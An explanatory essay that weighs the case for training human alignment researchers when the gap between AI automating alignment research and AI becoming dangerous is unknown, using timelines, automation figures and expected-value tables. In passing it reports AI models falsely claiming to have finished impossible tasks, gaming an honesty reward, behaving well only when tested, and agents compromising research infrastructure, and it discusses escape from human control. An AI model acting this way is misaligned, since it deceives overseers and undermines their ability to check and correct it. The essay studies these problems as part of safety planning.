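# Training human alignment researchers when the length of the automation window is unknown

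## What the automation window is, and why its length matters for training people

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Most alignment researchers work at companies that build large AI models, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, universities and nonprofit laboratories. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hopes that automated researchers will help solve the alignment problem. Nobody knows how long people could rely on such researchers before the AI systems became dangerous themselves. This matters when deciding whether to train more human researchers, because training takes time, and the work left for trainees will depend on what AI can do when they finish.

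### What alignment researchers do

A company might suspect that its coding assistant tells users a job is done when it is not. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of samples.

A researcher studying why a model falsely claims success might begin by writing impossible tasks, such as a request to make a program pass two tests that contradict each other. She runs the model on them a few hundred times and counts the false claims. She then knows how often the model makes them, but not why. The model may have misread the test results, or its training may have rewarded reports that looked finished, and each problem needs a different fix. So she reads transcripts, rewords the tasks and gives the model an easy way to admit failure.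 She may also train a probe, a small statistical tool that searches the model's internal activity for signs that it registers the task as unsolved while reporting success. If the evidence suggests that the rewards are the cause, she changes the training so that an honest admission is rewarded more than a false claim, and then she measures again.

If the rate falls to 1%, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise her tests and behave well only there. It is easy to give a test away by accident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can see. A scheming model is one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Even if the model has really improved on coding tasks, it may behave differently when it gives medical advice, or in situations where the stakes are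 too high to stage a test safely.

Her work mixes two sorts of task, which Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place at opposite ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as writing the code for the experiment or counting false claims, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met it. A fuzzy task has no such test, and competent judges may disagree. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they can't state the rule they use. The trouble comes with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues put two parts of alignment research in that group: deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about behaviour outside the tests, and drawing up an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to judge how likely an AI system is to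 be safe. The assessment is hard partly because ten experiments that share one mistaken assumption are worth much less than ten independent ones, and it is difficult to know how much less.

Researchers who make AI more capable can measure their progress more easily than alignment researchers can. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot get an equivalent score, because they would have to release a possibly dangerous model and wait to see whether it did harm. AI may therefore speed up capabilities research before it speeds up alignment research, which would affect how long any safe period of automation lasts.

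### Two dates and the gap between them

Let R be the date when AI becomes able to do most alignment research well, and D the date when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control for good. The safe automation window is D minus R, which can be short, long, or negative if D comes first. The dates below are invented, and only their order and spacing matter.

```
            2027      2028      2029      2030      2031
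negative    |-------------------DxxxxxxxxxR---------|
short       |-------------------R==D----------------|
long        |-------------------R===================D
```

The equals signs mark a safe automation window. The top line shows the no-window case. For a year, marked with crosses, AI is already dangerous but still cannot do most alignment research, so people must do the crucial work. The bottom line shows a long-window case, in which AI does most alignment research for a year or more while it is still safe to use, and people direct and judge what it produces. Here the window lasts two years. On the middle line it lasts about four months, which is enough time for AI to do a great deal of research but perhaps not enough for anyone to absorb it.

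Either D or R could come first. D could arrive early because breaking into a computer network either succeeds or fails, which gives AI developers clear feedback for training a model to do it, while weighing conflicting evidence about a model's honesty offers no such feedback. But R could come first by a wide margin, especially if companies or governments slow the development of stronger models, because an AI system that runs good experiments inside a company's monitored machines is far less capable than one that could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

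In the full-replacement case, AI does alignment research, including the checking, so well that human researchers add little. This case differs from both of the others because it depends on the quality of the AI's work as much as on timing. A long window might begin with people as indispensable judges and end in full replacement, and the question for a trainee is then how many useful years they would have before then.

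Real outcomes lie on a continuum between these cases. Neither R nor D is a single day, because AI takes over research task by task, and how dangerous a model is depends partly on what its owners let it access and how closely they monitor it. The cases are reference points for asking what a trained person would be doing.

The timeline also shows why the window's length matters for training. The training lag is the time between starting to train and doing useful independent research or judging. Someone who starts in January 2027 with a one-year lag is ready in January 2028. That gives them a year to work before the danger date on the top line, and they are in place when the window opens on the other two. With a three-year lag, they are ready in January 2030, which is too late on the top and middle lines and leaves one year of the window for judging AI research on the bottom line.

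### How far automation has come

Nothing measures R directly. The best-known substitute comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of technical tasks, then run AI models on the same tasks to find each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that the horizon of leading models rose from about four minutes to about twelve hours in two years. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it evaluated in March 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a twelve-hour horizon still fails half of the twelve-hour tasks. METR can also score only tasks that have a definite test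 of success, so the horizon describes crisp work and gives little indication of whether a model could draw the right conclusion from the researcher's 1%.

Two companies have published figures on AI's role in their own research. Anthropic's appeared in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that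 more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

The 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, most of which aims at more capable models, and Anthropic did not publish a separate figure for alignment. The closest available data is a breakdown of computing power for one week in July. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out. The Business Times, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served both aims equally, which makes the safety shares conservative. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training large models. AI-run research at Anthropic may therefore lean somewhat more towards safety than the rest does, but these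 figures don't measure how much alignment research Claude leads or how well it does so.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), eleven days before Anthropic's claim, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher, set for March 2028.

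This corresponds fairly closely to what Bowkis and colleagues call an early stage of automation, in which AI agents run experiments while people choose the targets and assemble the overall safety assessment. In their late stage, the agents also propose new lines of research and write the assessments, and people judge them much as a funding body judges its grantees. Automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents set up to propose, run and report alignment experiments by themselves, already exist on an experimental scale. OpenAI expects automated AI research to extend naturally to alignment, writing that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That seems right for crisp tasks, but for fuzzy ones it depends on skill acquired where success is easy to measure carrying over to work where it is not, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

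Both laboratories used their own models to measure their own work. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success on its researchers' tasks, and calls its measurements preliminary. Neither method is unreasonable at this scale, but a model that overrates work that looks finished would inflate both results. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already identified dependence on what companies choose to release as a weakness of the evidence.

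In May 2026 METR (2026), an outside organization, reviewed the case Anthropic had made about the risks of automated research in its February risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was a closer examination based on extensive access to the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports significant uncertainty among both its own researchers and Anthropic's. Outsiders therefore know more than they did in September, but they still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

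There is less evidence about D, though there were some warning signs in 2026. In July OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system for a time. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it restricted work on the model to more secure environments. In the following week the computing power allotted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, and researchers moved much of that computing power to other models. These events don't show when a catastrophe could happen, but they suggest that a safe automation window could be shorter in practice than D minus R, since a company may have to restrict its best AI research system well before that system could cause a catastrophe.

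Meanwhile the work left to people is changing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them to a person. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. Yet juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Technical hiring grew overall, so the number of juniors hired fell less sharply than their share, if it fell at all. One company's hiring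 also proves little about the field. But if other laboratories follow, employers will want experienced judgment while offering fewer of the jobs where people have usually acquired it.

The claim examined here is that training human alignment researchers now is worthwhile whether the safe automation window turns out to be absent or long, because if there is no window, trained people would do the crucial research themselves, and if it is long, they would direct and judge the AI's research. Training would be least useful if AI fully replaced those people soon after they were ready. Whether the claim is true depends on what trained people add beyond what AI systems and untrained people could do without them, and on how long training takes.

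## The argument that training pays off in every case, premise by premise

The case for training human alignment researchers depends on several separate claims, and people who doubt it usually doubt only one or two of them.

1. If there is no safe automation window, people must do the decisive alignment research themselves.
2. If the window is long, people must direct the AI's research and judge its results.
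3. Both roles call for largely the same skills.
4. Those skills take so long to acquire that nobody can wait to learn the window's length before starting to train.
5. So training people now is a good bet, however long the window turns out to be.

### Where each premise could fail

Premise 1 is almost true by definition, but an argument for training also has to show that additional people matter. Newcomers would have to be ready before the danger date and achieve something that the existing researchers would not. AI systems that can't do most alignment research can still write code and run experiments, so by then one experienced researcher may be able to do work that used to take a whole team, which would leave less for newcomers to do.

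Premise 2 is false in the full-replacement case. In other cases, the need for specially trained judges depends on the kind of research. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, much alignment work is empirical and looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Other alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences. A competent scientist from another field might soon learn to judge the empirical work, which would reduce the advantage of years of alignment training. On the most difficult questions, even long training may not make people good judges. Training therefore helps most with research that is hard to judge but that people can learn to judge.

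Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. That would leave hardly any time to train new judges, so they would have to be trained beforehand. The forecast assumes that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, rejects this assumption, arguing that progress depends on building institutional capacity and that structural barriers hold it back more than any lack of intelligence. If so, more capable AI would not soon remove the need for people, which supports premise 2. But a company with many skilled judges and no procedure for acting on their verdicts would gain little by training more of them.

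There is good reason to believe premise 3, at least in part. A researcher who suspects that her model has learned to recognise her tests would look for the same flaw in an AI agent's report. But she also writes code, processes data and runs standard experiments, and someone judging an AI's work needs those skills much less. In March 2026 David Demitri Africa predicted that AI would almost fully automate such clearly specified work, for most alignment-relevant tasks, within six to twelve months. He concluded that the field should not hire or fund people primarily to do it. He may be expecting this too soon, since people at OpenAI still intervened over the summer in more than half of the longer tasks its agents completed. Even so, a programme that mainly teaches execution would prepare people for the part of the job that AI is likely to take over in either case.

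Trainees may not be able to learn the judgment without learning the execution. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, Toby Ord of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative warns that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task to AI misses the understanding she would have gained by doing it. If that is true of most tasks, trainees may have to do some work that AI could do faster. Premises 3 and 4 would then be linked, because the more the two roles share, the longer the shared skills may take to learn.

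Premise 4 supports training now only if the training lag falls within a certain range. Call the lag L. Let T be the time from now until the field needs the trained people, and let W be the warning time, meaning how long before that point people learn which case they are in. If L is shorter than W, they can wait for the warning and train people then. If L is longer than T, anyone who starts now will finish too late. The argument therefore needs

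```
W < L < T
```

In the earlier no-window timeline, the danger date falls at the start of 2029. For someone who starts training at the beginning of 2027, T is at most two years, so with six months' warning the argument works for lags between six months and two years. Evidence that expertise takes a long time to form can therefore weaken the case for training as easily as strengthen it. A long window allows longer lags, because people who finish training after it opens can still judge research for the rest of it.

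### Some value in each case, or the best use in each case

If premises 1 to 4 are all true, training has some value both if there is no window and if there is a long one. This is a weak conclusion, because most spending on AI safety has some value in both cases. Training uses money, and it also leaves the experienced researchers who mentor newcomers with less time for their own experiments. A funder needs to know what the same money and hours would achieve elsewhere.

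Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates two quantities that such a comparison needs. One is the probability of each scenario. The other is the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario occurs, which Forethought calls leverage. Multiplying the two for each scenario and adding the products gives the strategy's expected value:

```
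expected value = P(no window)        × impact if no window
               + P(long window)      × impact if long window
               + P(full replacement) × impact if full replacement
```

The claim that training pays off in every case could mean only that its impact is above zero in each case, or it could mean that training beats every other use of the money in each case. The second reading would let a funder choose training without estimating any probabilities, but premises 1 to 4 don't support it because they don't compare training with other uses. A funder needs a claim between these two, that training has the highest expected value across the cases. That can be true even if training is much worse than another use in one of them.

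*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* is by a member of staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. It argues that many of the people being hired at the margin by organisations such as METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams would have more impact if they founded, or joined early, organisations that build up the field. One reason it gives is that someone who brings in several capable people may achieve more through them than she could alone. It also presents evidence that earlier projects of this kind had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety.

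80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that in one of the funder's surveys, over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important factors in their choice of path. This is good evidence that such projects influence careers, though respondents may misjudge what influenced them, and a survey of people in the field misses those the projects reached but did not influence. It is weaker evidence that the projects were the best use of resources, which also depends on how useful the recruits' work was and what the organisers would otherwise have done. Capacity building is also broader than training researchers, since it includes persuading people to enter the field.

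### When a unit of work is worth most

Ord set out a general way to make such comparisons in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He considers when an hour of work against existential risks, such as human extinction, does the most good, and gives one reason to work later and four to work sooner.

The reason to wait is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the greatest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

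The first reason to start early is course setting, because if a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, an earlier correction saves more effort. The second is self-improvement, because a person who gains a skill early in a career has more years to use it, provided that the skill lasts and needs little upkeep. The third is growth, which means using an hour now to obtain more hours later, for example by recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord suggests that an early hour used this way could very well produce a hundred. The fourth is serial depth. Some research has stages that must be completed in order, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord is least certain of this last factor, and the examples he knows from business involve delays of a couple of years at most.

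Training counts as self-improvement for the trainee and as growth for the field. It also avoids much of the nearsightedness problem, because a capable researcher can turn to whichever question proves important. In 2014 Ord advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He thought work on growth or a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. This seems to strongly endorse training first and researching later.

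But Ord assumed that most of the AI risk lay 25 to 35 years ahead. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a group of leading researchers. He thought that a movement could grow by a double-digit percentage each year. At 20%, it would grow about 95-fold in 25 years but only 1.7-fold in three. Nearsightedness also matters less now, because researchers can run experiments on models much closer to the ones that worry them. Over a horizon of a few years, Ord's reasoning therefore gives far more weight to direct research than it did in 2014. He expected the balance to change, and suggested that the best career advice might move over the coming decades from movement building towards specialist technical work. A short horizon reduces the value of training less than that of recruitment, because a trained person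 is useful as soon as she is ready, whether or not she brings in anyone else.

Training is also hard to separate from research. A reader who replied to the version cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project observed that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, and that concrete work teaches things that theorising cannot. Ord similarly concedes in the essay that early research can be worth doing for its effects on direction, credibility and growth. A mentor who supervises a newcomer on a real experiment gets some research and some training done in the same hours.

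Two readers also disagreed in the replies about whether early contributions count for more. One argued that someone who starts before a field expands does a larger share of its total work. The other answered that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves harder ones for those who follow, so the two effects cancel, except where early work causes more work to follow. If that exception applies to alignment, early researchers matter partly because they recruit others, which is Ord's growth effect.

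In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. He lists training promising students in AI safety or governance among the actions that can have large benefits, but only after several years, and he thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue such actions. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time once they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

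In the 2026 interview Ord accepts that the loss for a five-year project might be as high as 50%, but says that a project with ten or a hundred times the impact would easily make up for it. His example is Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation that he co-founded in 2009 and that more than 10,000 people have joined. Training one researcher does not multiply impact on that scale unless she goes on to train others or to direct a great deal of AI work. The chance of transformative AI arriving first also understates the risk that her training will be wasted, because AI could replace her at alignment research some time before it transformed the world.

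A reader who replied to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* expects less time, and puts the probability of fully automated AI research and development at perhaps 25% in under two and a half years and 50% in under five. On those odds, a five-year project would lose about half of its value. The same reader believes that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if timelines prove long, but that in practice work aimed at long timelines is less likely to be useful if they prove short. For training, this favours a programme that makes people useful within a year over a doctorate begun now, since those who finish the short programme would still be available if the window proved long.

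### Additive and multiplicative models

A trained researcher could have the kind of multiplier Ord has in mind if AI made her skill more productive. Whether AI would do this depends on how human and AI work combine, and *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple possibilities.

In the additive model, solving alignment takes a fixed amount of research, N. People contribute H, AI contributes A, and they succeed if

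```
H + A ≥ N
```

If human and AI work simply add together, one more unit of human work adds one unit to the total, however much AI does. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 90, doubling the human effort raises the total from 100 to 110. People who hold this view tend to regard most present research as marginal, because AI will do most of the work at crunch time, the last months or few years before dangerous AI. On this view, training adds little beyond the trainees' own output.

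In the multiplicative model, people act as research managers for AI systems that resemble graduate students. If S stands for people's skill in directing and judging research, useful output is

```
Q = S × A
```

Premise 2 amounts to saying that the long-window case is multiplicative, with output equal to skill times the amount of AI work, A. A 10% improvement in skill then raises output by 10%, and one more unit of skill adds A units of output. If A grows tenfold before crunch time, each unit of skill becomes ten times as valuable, which is how the post concludes that the research experience people build up today will be worth ten times as much at crunch time. The tenfold figure is a guess, but the same reasoning applies to any growth in A.

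One commenter on the post accepts that people will manage AI researchers but doubts that a shortage of good managers will hold research back for long. The commenter would rather work on scalable oversight, methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Better oversight would let a company use stronger models at the same risk of catastrophe, and would help with everyone's research at once. The answer was that nobody has a scientific way to tell whether two plans carry the same risk, and that finding one would take fundamental research. The exchange leaves open how long skilled judges would be scarce, but it suggests that building the methods meant to replace their expertise would itself require expertise.

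A slightly different formula captures that disagreement. Suppose people have J hours for judging and can properly check k units of AI work per hour. The reliable output is then the smaller of A, the amount of work AI produces, and k × J. If AI produces 90 units and people can check only 30, doubling the hours of equally skilled judging doubles the reliable output to 60. Once people can check all 90, more judges add nothing. Anthropic's staff were in the first situation by August 2026, when human attention had become the bottleneck on their work with AI agents. Better oversight methods would increase k, and a small number of judges might then be enough.

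Another reader calls present AI models competence multipliers and adds that some people's competence is negative. The reader gets value from the models only on questions whose answers are almost familiar, where the reader can reject a convincing wrong answer and verify a right one. In the formula, a negative S means more AI work makes matters worse, as when a confident but mistaken judge approves a hundred flawed studies instead of one. Someone with a little training could do more harm than someone with none, if the training persuaded a company to let her approve results. The multiplicative model therefore supports deepening the skill of a fairly small group more than it supports training as many beginners as possible.

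### When it would make sense to stop training people

The case against training new people starts from a hypothetical AI system, SafeAlignmentSolver, which does alignment research safely, effectively and at a scale that would make human effort obsolete. Nobody has shown that such a system is possible. But AI systems already do basic safety research, and after some further training they seem to have some research taste, the ability to tell which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing or believing. Current systems also suggest that an AI can do scientific work without being capable of seizing power, though it was once reasonable to expect otherwise. This makes the no-window case somewhat less likely.

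If SafeAlignmentSolver is possible, the most valuable thing people can do is make sure the leading AI companies build it, use it to solve alignment and implement its solution before they create something they cannot control. Learning to interpret neural networks would contribute little to this. A few people might still manage large numbers of AI researchers, but a company would be unwise to give those jobs to beginners. Research done today would keep some of its value because its results would exist before the system arrived, but training new researchers would not, since the benefits come only later. If the system were due tomorrow, there would be no point in running this summer's session of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers.

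It is not due tomorrow, so the practical question is about dates. Let F be the date on which AI makes a newcomer's technical work superfluous. Someone who starts training at time t with a lag of L will be useful for

```
F − (t + L)
```

years, or not at all if the result is negative. A person who starts in January 2027 and needs a year has only six useful months if F is July 2028. F also differs between tasks. AI may learn to design benchmarks well before it can weigh conflicting evidence about a model's honesty, and training in benchmark design should then stop first. There could also be a period of weeks or years in which it makes sense for people to keep working alongside the machines. Prospective trainees would like to know what evidence would show that F was within twelve months, and there is no agreed answer.

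Anyone who believes that F is near should accept this argument, but it is hard to find out whether F is near. Deciding that an AI's alignment research no longer needs human checking requires an overall safety assessment, which is among the tasks where AI's work is hardest to test. A system whose research was persuasive but subtly wrong could look just like SafeAlignmentSolver to people without the training to find the errors. A small number of experienced researchers may be able to make this decision, in which case the argument still counts against training large numbers of beginners. But letting expertise lapse because of a forecast would be risky, since rebuilding it could take a long time if the forecast were wrong.

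### A worked comparison

Suppose a funder can spend a fixed sum either on training newcomers or on direct alignment research now. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Case | Training | Direct research now |
|---|---|---|
| No window | 6 | 5 |
| Long window | 8 | 3 |
| Full replacement | 0 | 2 |

With no window, training and doing research now are both useful, and training is slightly ahead if the trainees are ready in time. With a long window, training does best under the multiplicative model, while AI can soon redo or overtake much of today's research. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares this to space travel, where a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040 with better engines. The same reasoning would apply to training only if AI also made people much quicker to train.

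In the full-replacement case the trainees arrive too late to add anything, but direct research keeps a little value. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research can give a future AI researcher something specific to pursue, so that people rely less on the AI's own judgment about what to work on. Nesov adds that the judgment of today's researchers makes it possible to write better prompts for those systems. The usual objection is that if AI is only a few years away, work on unfinished theory takes time from work on the safety of existing models, which is why the payoff here is only 2.

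Let q be the probability of full replacement, and let the other two cases be equally likely, so that each has probability (1 − q)/2. The expected values are

```
training = 6(1 − q)/2 + 8(1 − q)/2 + 0q = 7(1 − q) = 7 − 7q
research = 5(1 − q)/2 + 3(1 − q)/2 + 2q = 4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q
```

Training is better when

```
7 − 7q > 4 − 2q
     3 > 5q
     q < 0.6
```

Training therefore has the higher expected value as long as the probability of full replacement is below 60%. At exactly 60%, both choices have an expected value of 2.8. In this table, only direct research has some value in every case, yet training is the better choice over a wide range of probabilities.

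The result is sensitive to the training lag. If only half of the trainees are ready in time for the no-window case, their payoff there falls from 6 to 3, and training is worth 3(1 − q)/2 + 8(1 − q)/2, or 5.5(1 − q). The condition becomes

```
5.5 − 5.5q > 4 − 2q
       1.5 > 3.5q
         q < 0.43 (approximately)
```

More generally, if a fraction r of the trainees are ready in time, the threshold is 3r/(3r + 2). If a quarter are ready, it is about 27%. If none are ready, it is zero, so training never beats direct research, even though training is far better in the long-window case.

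The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the first two cases are equally likely. If full replacement were impossible and half of the trainees were ready in time, direct research would still be the better choice whenever the probability of no window exceeded five in seven, about 71%. Someone who is fairly sure there will be no window and thinks training is slow should therefore fund direct research now, while someone who expects a long window should fund training unless full replacement also seems likely.

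A funder might instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If she trains people, her regret is greatest under full replacement, where she does 2 worse than if she had funded direct research. If she funds research, it is greatest in a long window, where she does 5 worse than if she had trained people. Under this rule she would choose training even if she thought full replacement 90% likely, although its expected value would then be 0.7 against 2.2 for research. Ord considers it a mistake to minimise regret instead of maximising impact. The slogan that training pays off whatever happens can encourage this mistake by drawing attention away from how likely each case is.

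The table also treats the choice as all or nothing. In practice, the first few good trainees are probably worth more than the hundredth, and the most promising experiments more than the least promising, so a funder could do best by paying for some of each. Ord similarly recommends that the AI safety community prepare for every plausible timeframe, while individuals specialise according to their opportunities. An experienced researcher with a promising experiment and little talent for mentoring should probably run the experiment, even if the field as a whole needs more training.

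## Trained people as the workforce when there is no safe window

If there is no safe window, people have to do the decisive work themselves, probably in a hurry. Whether training more of them now would help depends on what that work is, how many people could already do it, and whether they would be able to act on what they found.

### What the work would be

Anthropic dealt with a mild version of the problem in February 2026, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). While training Claude Mythos Preview, its staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had picked up the habit from training tasks that did. It was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training by going back to a saved copy of the model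 from before it learned these habits, then changed the training tasks and resumed training.

Someone had to see that the odd comments mattered, work out where they came from, and judge that the older copy was free of the problem. The same jobs would be harder in crunch time. A model capable of causing a catastrophe might hide the behaviour researchers were looking for. A researcher who would normally run twenty experiments over two months might have a week to run three, so she would have to choose the ones whose results could change the decision and read them correctly the first time. She or a colleague would then have to combine all the evidence into an overall safety assessment. Somebody would have to use that incomplete evidence to tell the company's leadership whether to stop while rivals carried on.

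AI would still help with coding and testing. But if there is no safe window, people have reason to distrust that AI, and they need enough skill to notice when it misleads them.

### Preparing the people of the final years

Many people in the field expect most alignment work to happen very late. Until dangerous models exist, researchers have to study weaker ones, which may fail in different ways. Near the end, they can experiment on systems built like the ones that matter and quickly learn whether a fix works. People often cite this to explain why today's research matters mainly as groundwork. A broader conclusion, argued in 2021, is that if the last few months or years are decisive, the main task until then is to equip the people who will be working in them, and finished research is only one way to do that.

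Alignment research in 2021 was mostly theoretical, partly because there were no powerful systems to experiment on. That has largely changed. The other reason was a worry that fixing the failures people can see would leave the ones they can't recognise, so only a deep theory of intelligence would be safe to rely on. A 2021 argument was that even if this worry is right, theory often follows from practical engineering. People might learn most by trying many training methods on fairly powerful models, inspecting what happened inside them, and building the theory afterwards. They could practise this way of working in advance.

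The recommended preparations included learning in advance the subjects people would otherwise have to study under pressure, especially machine learning, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the mathematics of reasoning. People should also get better at noticing early that a line of research is going nowhere. For a week or a month each year, they should practise working with no regard to cost, to find out which expensive forms of help speed them up. They should also find out how much rest gives them the most output, because in an emergency people tend to keep working after extra hours start to do harm. They should practise adopting new AI tools, which may by then arrive every month, and train themselves to stay steady enough to make hard decisions when the stakes frighten them.

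Readers also suggested activities that are easier to organise, such as drills in which a team pretends a company has just announced a breakthrough. One reader said somebody should decide in advance who declares that crunch time has begun, since people could otherwise spend much of it arguing about whether it had.

Trained researchers can serve as this workforce only if they are at the frontier of AI capabilities and hold positions from which their work can get into the systems that companies deploy. A brilliant university researcher who has no access to the dangerous model, and whose advice nobody at the company reads, is not part of the crunch-time workforce. Training therefore has to include getting people into such positions, or at least making them credible enough for a company to let them in.

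Some items on the 2021 list have held up better than others. It put computer security among the less obvious subjects, with a question mark, but security turned out to be central to the most serious incidents of summer 2026. Its suggestion to practice with new tools looks well chosen, because investigators that summer depended heavily on AI agents whose faults they had to learn as they went. Nobody seems to have tested whether drills or periods of unlimited spending make alignment researchers better in an emergency. The general advice to prepare is therefore better supported than any particular item on the list.

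### Scarce hours

In a later, bolder version of the argument, 90% of the real work happens in the short gap between when a company finishes training its first model that could cause a catastrophe and when it starts using that model internally. The company would be under great pressure to shorten the gap, since it might be losing a billion dollars of revenue a day with competitors close behind. The researchers given access to the model might be far fewer than the field now has in total. Safety researchers' hours would then be the scarcest resource, so months of work now would be worthwhile if they saved days or even hours later.

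On this view, people should run alignment experiments today even though these are poor stand-ins for the ones that will matter later. Today's experiments give rough guidance, for example that method A is worth trying before method B. They produce reusable software. They also show who is good at what, so that nobody has to guess later who should attack a monitoring system and who should study a model's internal activity. The software and the knowledge of people's skills remain useful even if the experimental results prove worthless, and that knowledge is a benefit of training people.

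One critic replied that weak experiments can do harm because people tend to give them too much weight, and might enter crunch time with confident wrong ideas instead of none. The defender agreed, and thought the problem was worst among junior researchers, who may mistake their seniors' warnings for routine modesty. The critic suspected that senior researchers also give weak experiments too much weight. If this is right, training that covers the field's current results without teaching how little they prove could leave people worse prepared than before.

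Another reader doubted that there would be a clear gap. A company might gradually add and swap components in a system made of several models and tools, and realise only afterwards that the whole had become dangerous. An incident in July 2026 supports this doubt. The agents that broke into another company's systems did so during a test, and most of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Work that began only after a model was finished and its launch scheduled would have missed them. This weakens the 90% figure, which was already a guess, but strengthens the case for having trained people in place early, because nobody will announce when they are needed.

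### How many people there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, across 67 active organisations. This includes some security work, so it is broader than alignment research. The count had grown by about 21% a year. The compiler looked at each organisation's staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess at its number. A commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. The compiler thought part of the revision came from a change of method.

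Six months of crunch time with 604 researchers gives 302 researcher-years. A hundred more people who were ready on the first day would add 50 researcher-years. The table also shows the total if the commenter is right, and the total for only the four large AI companies in the count (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta).

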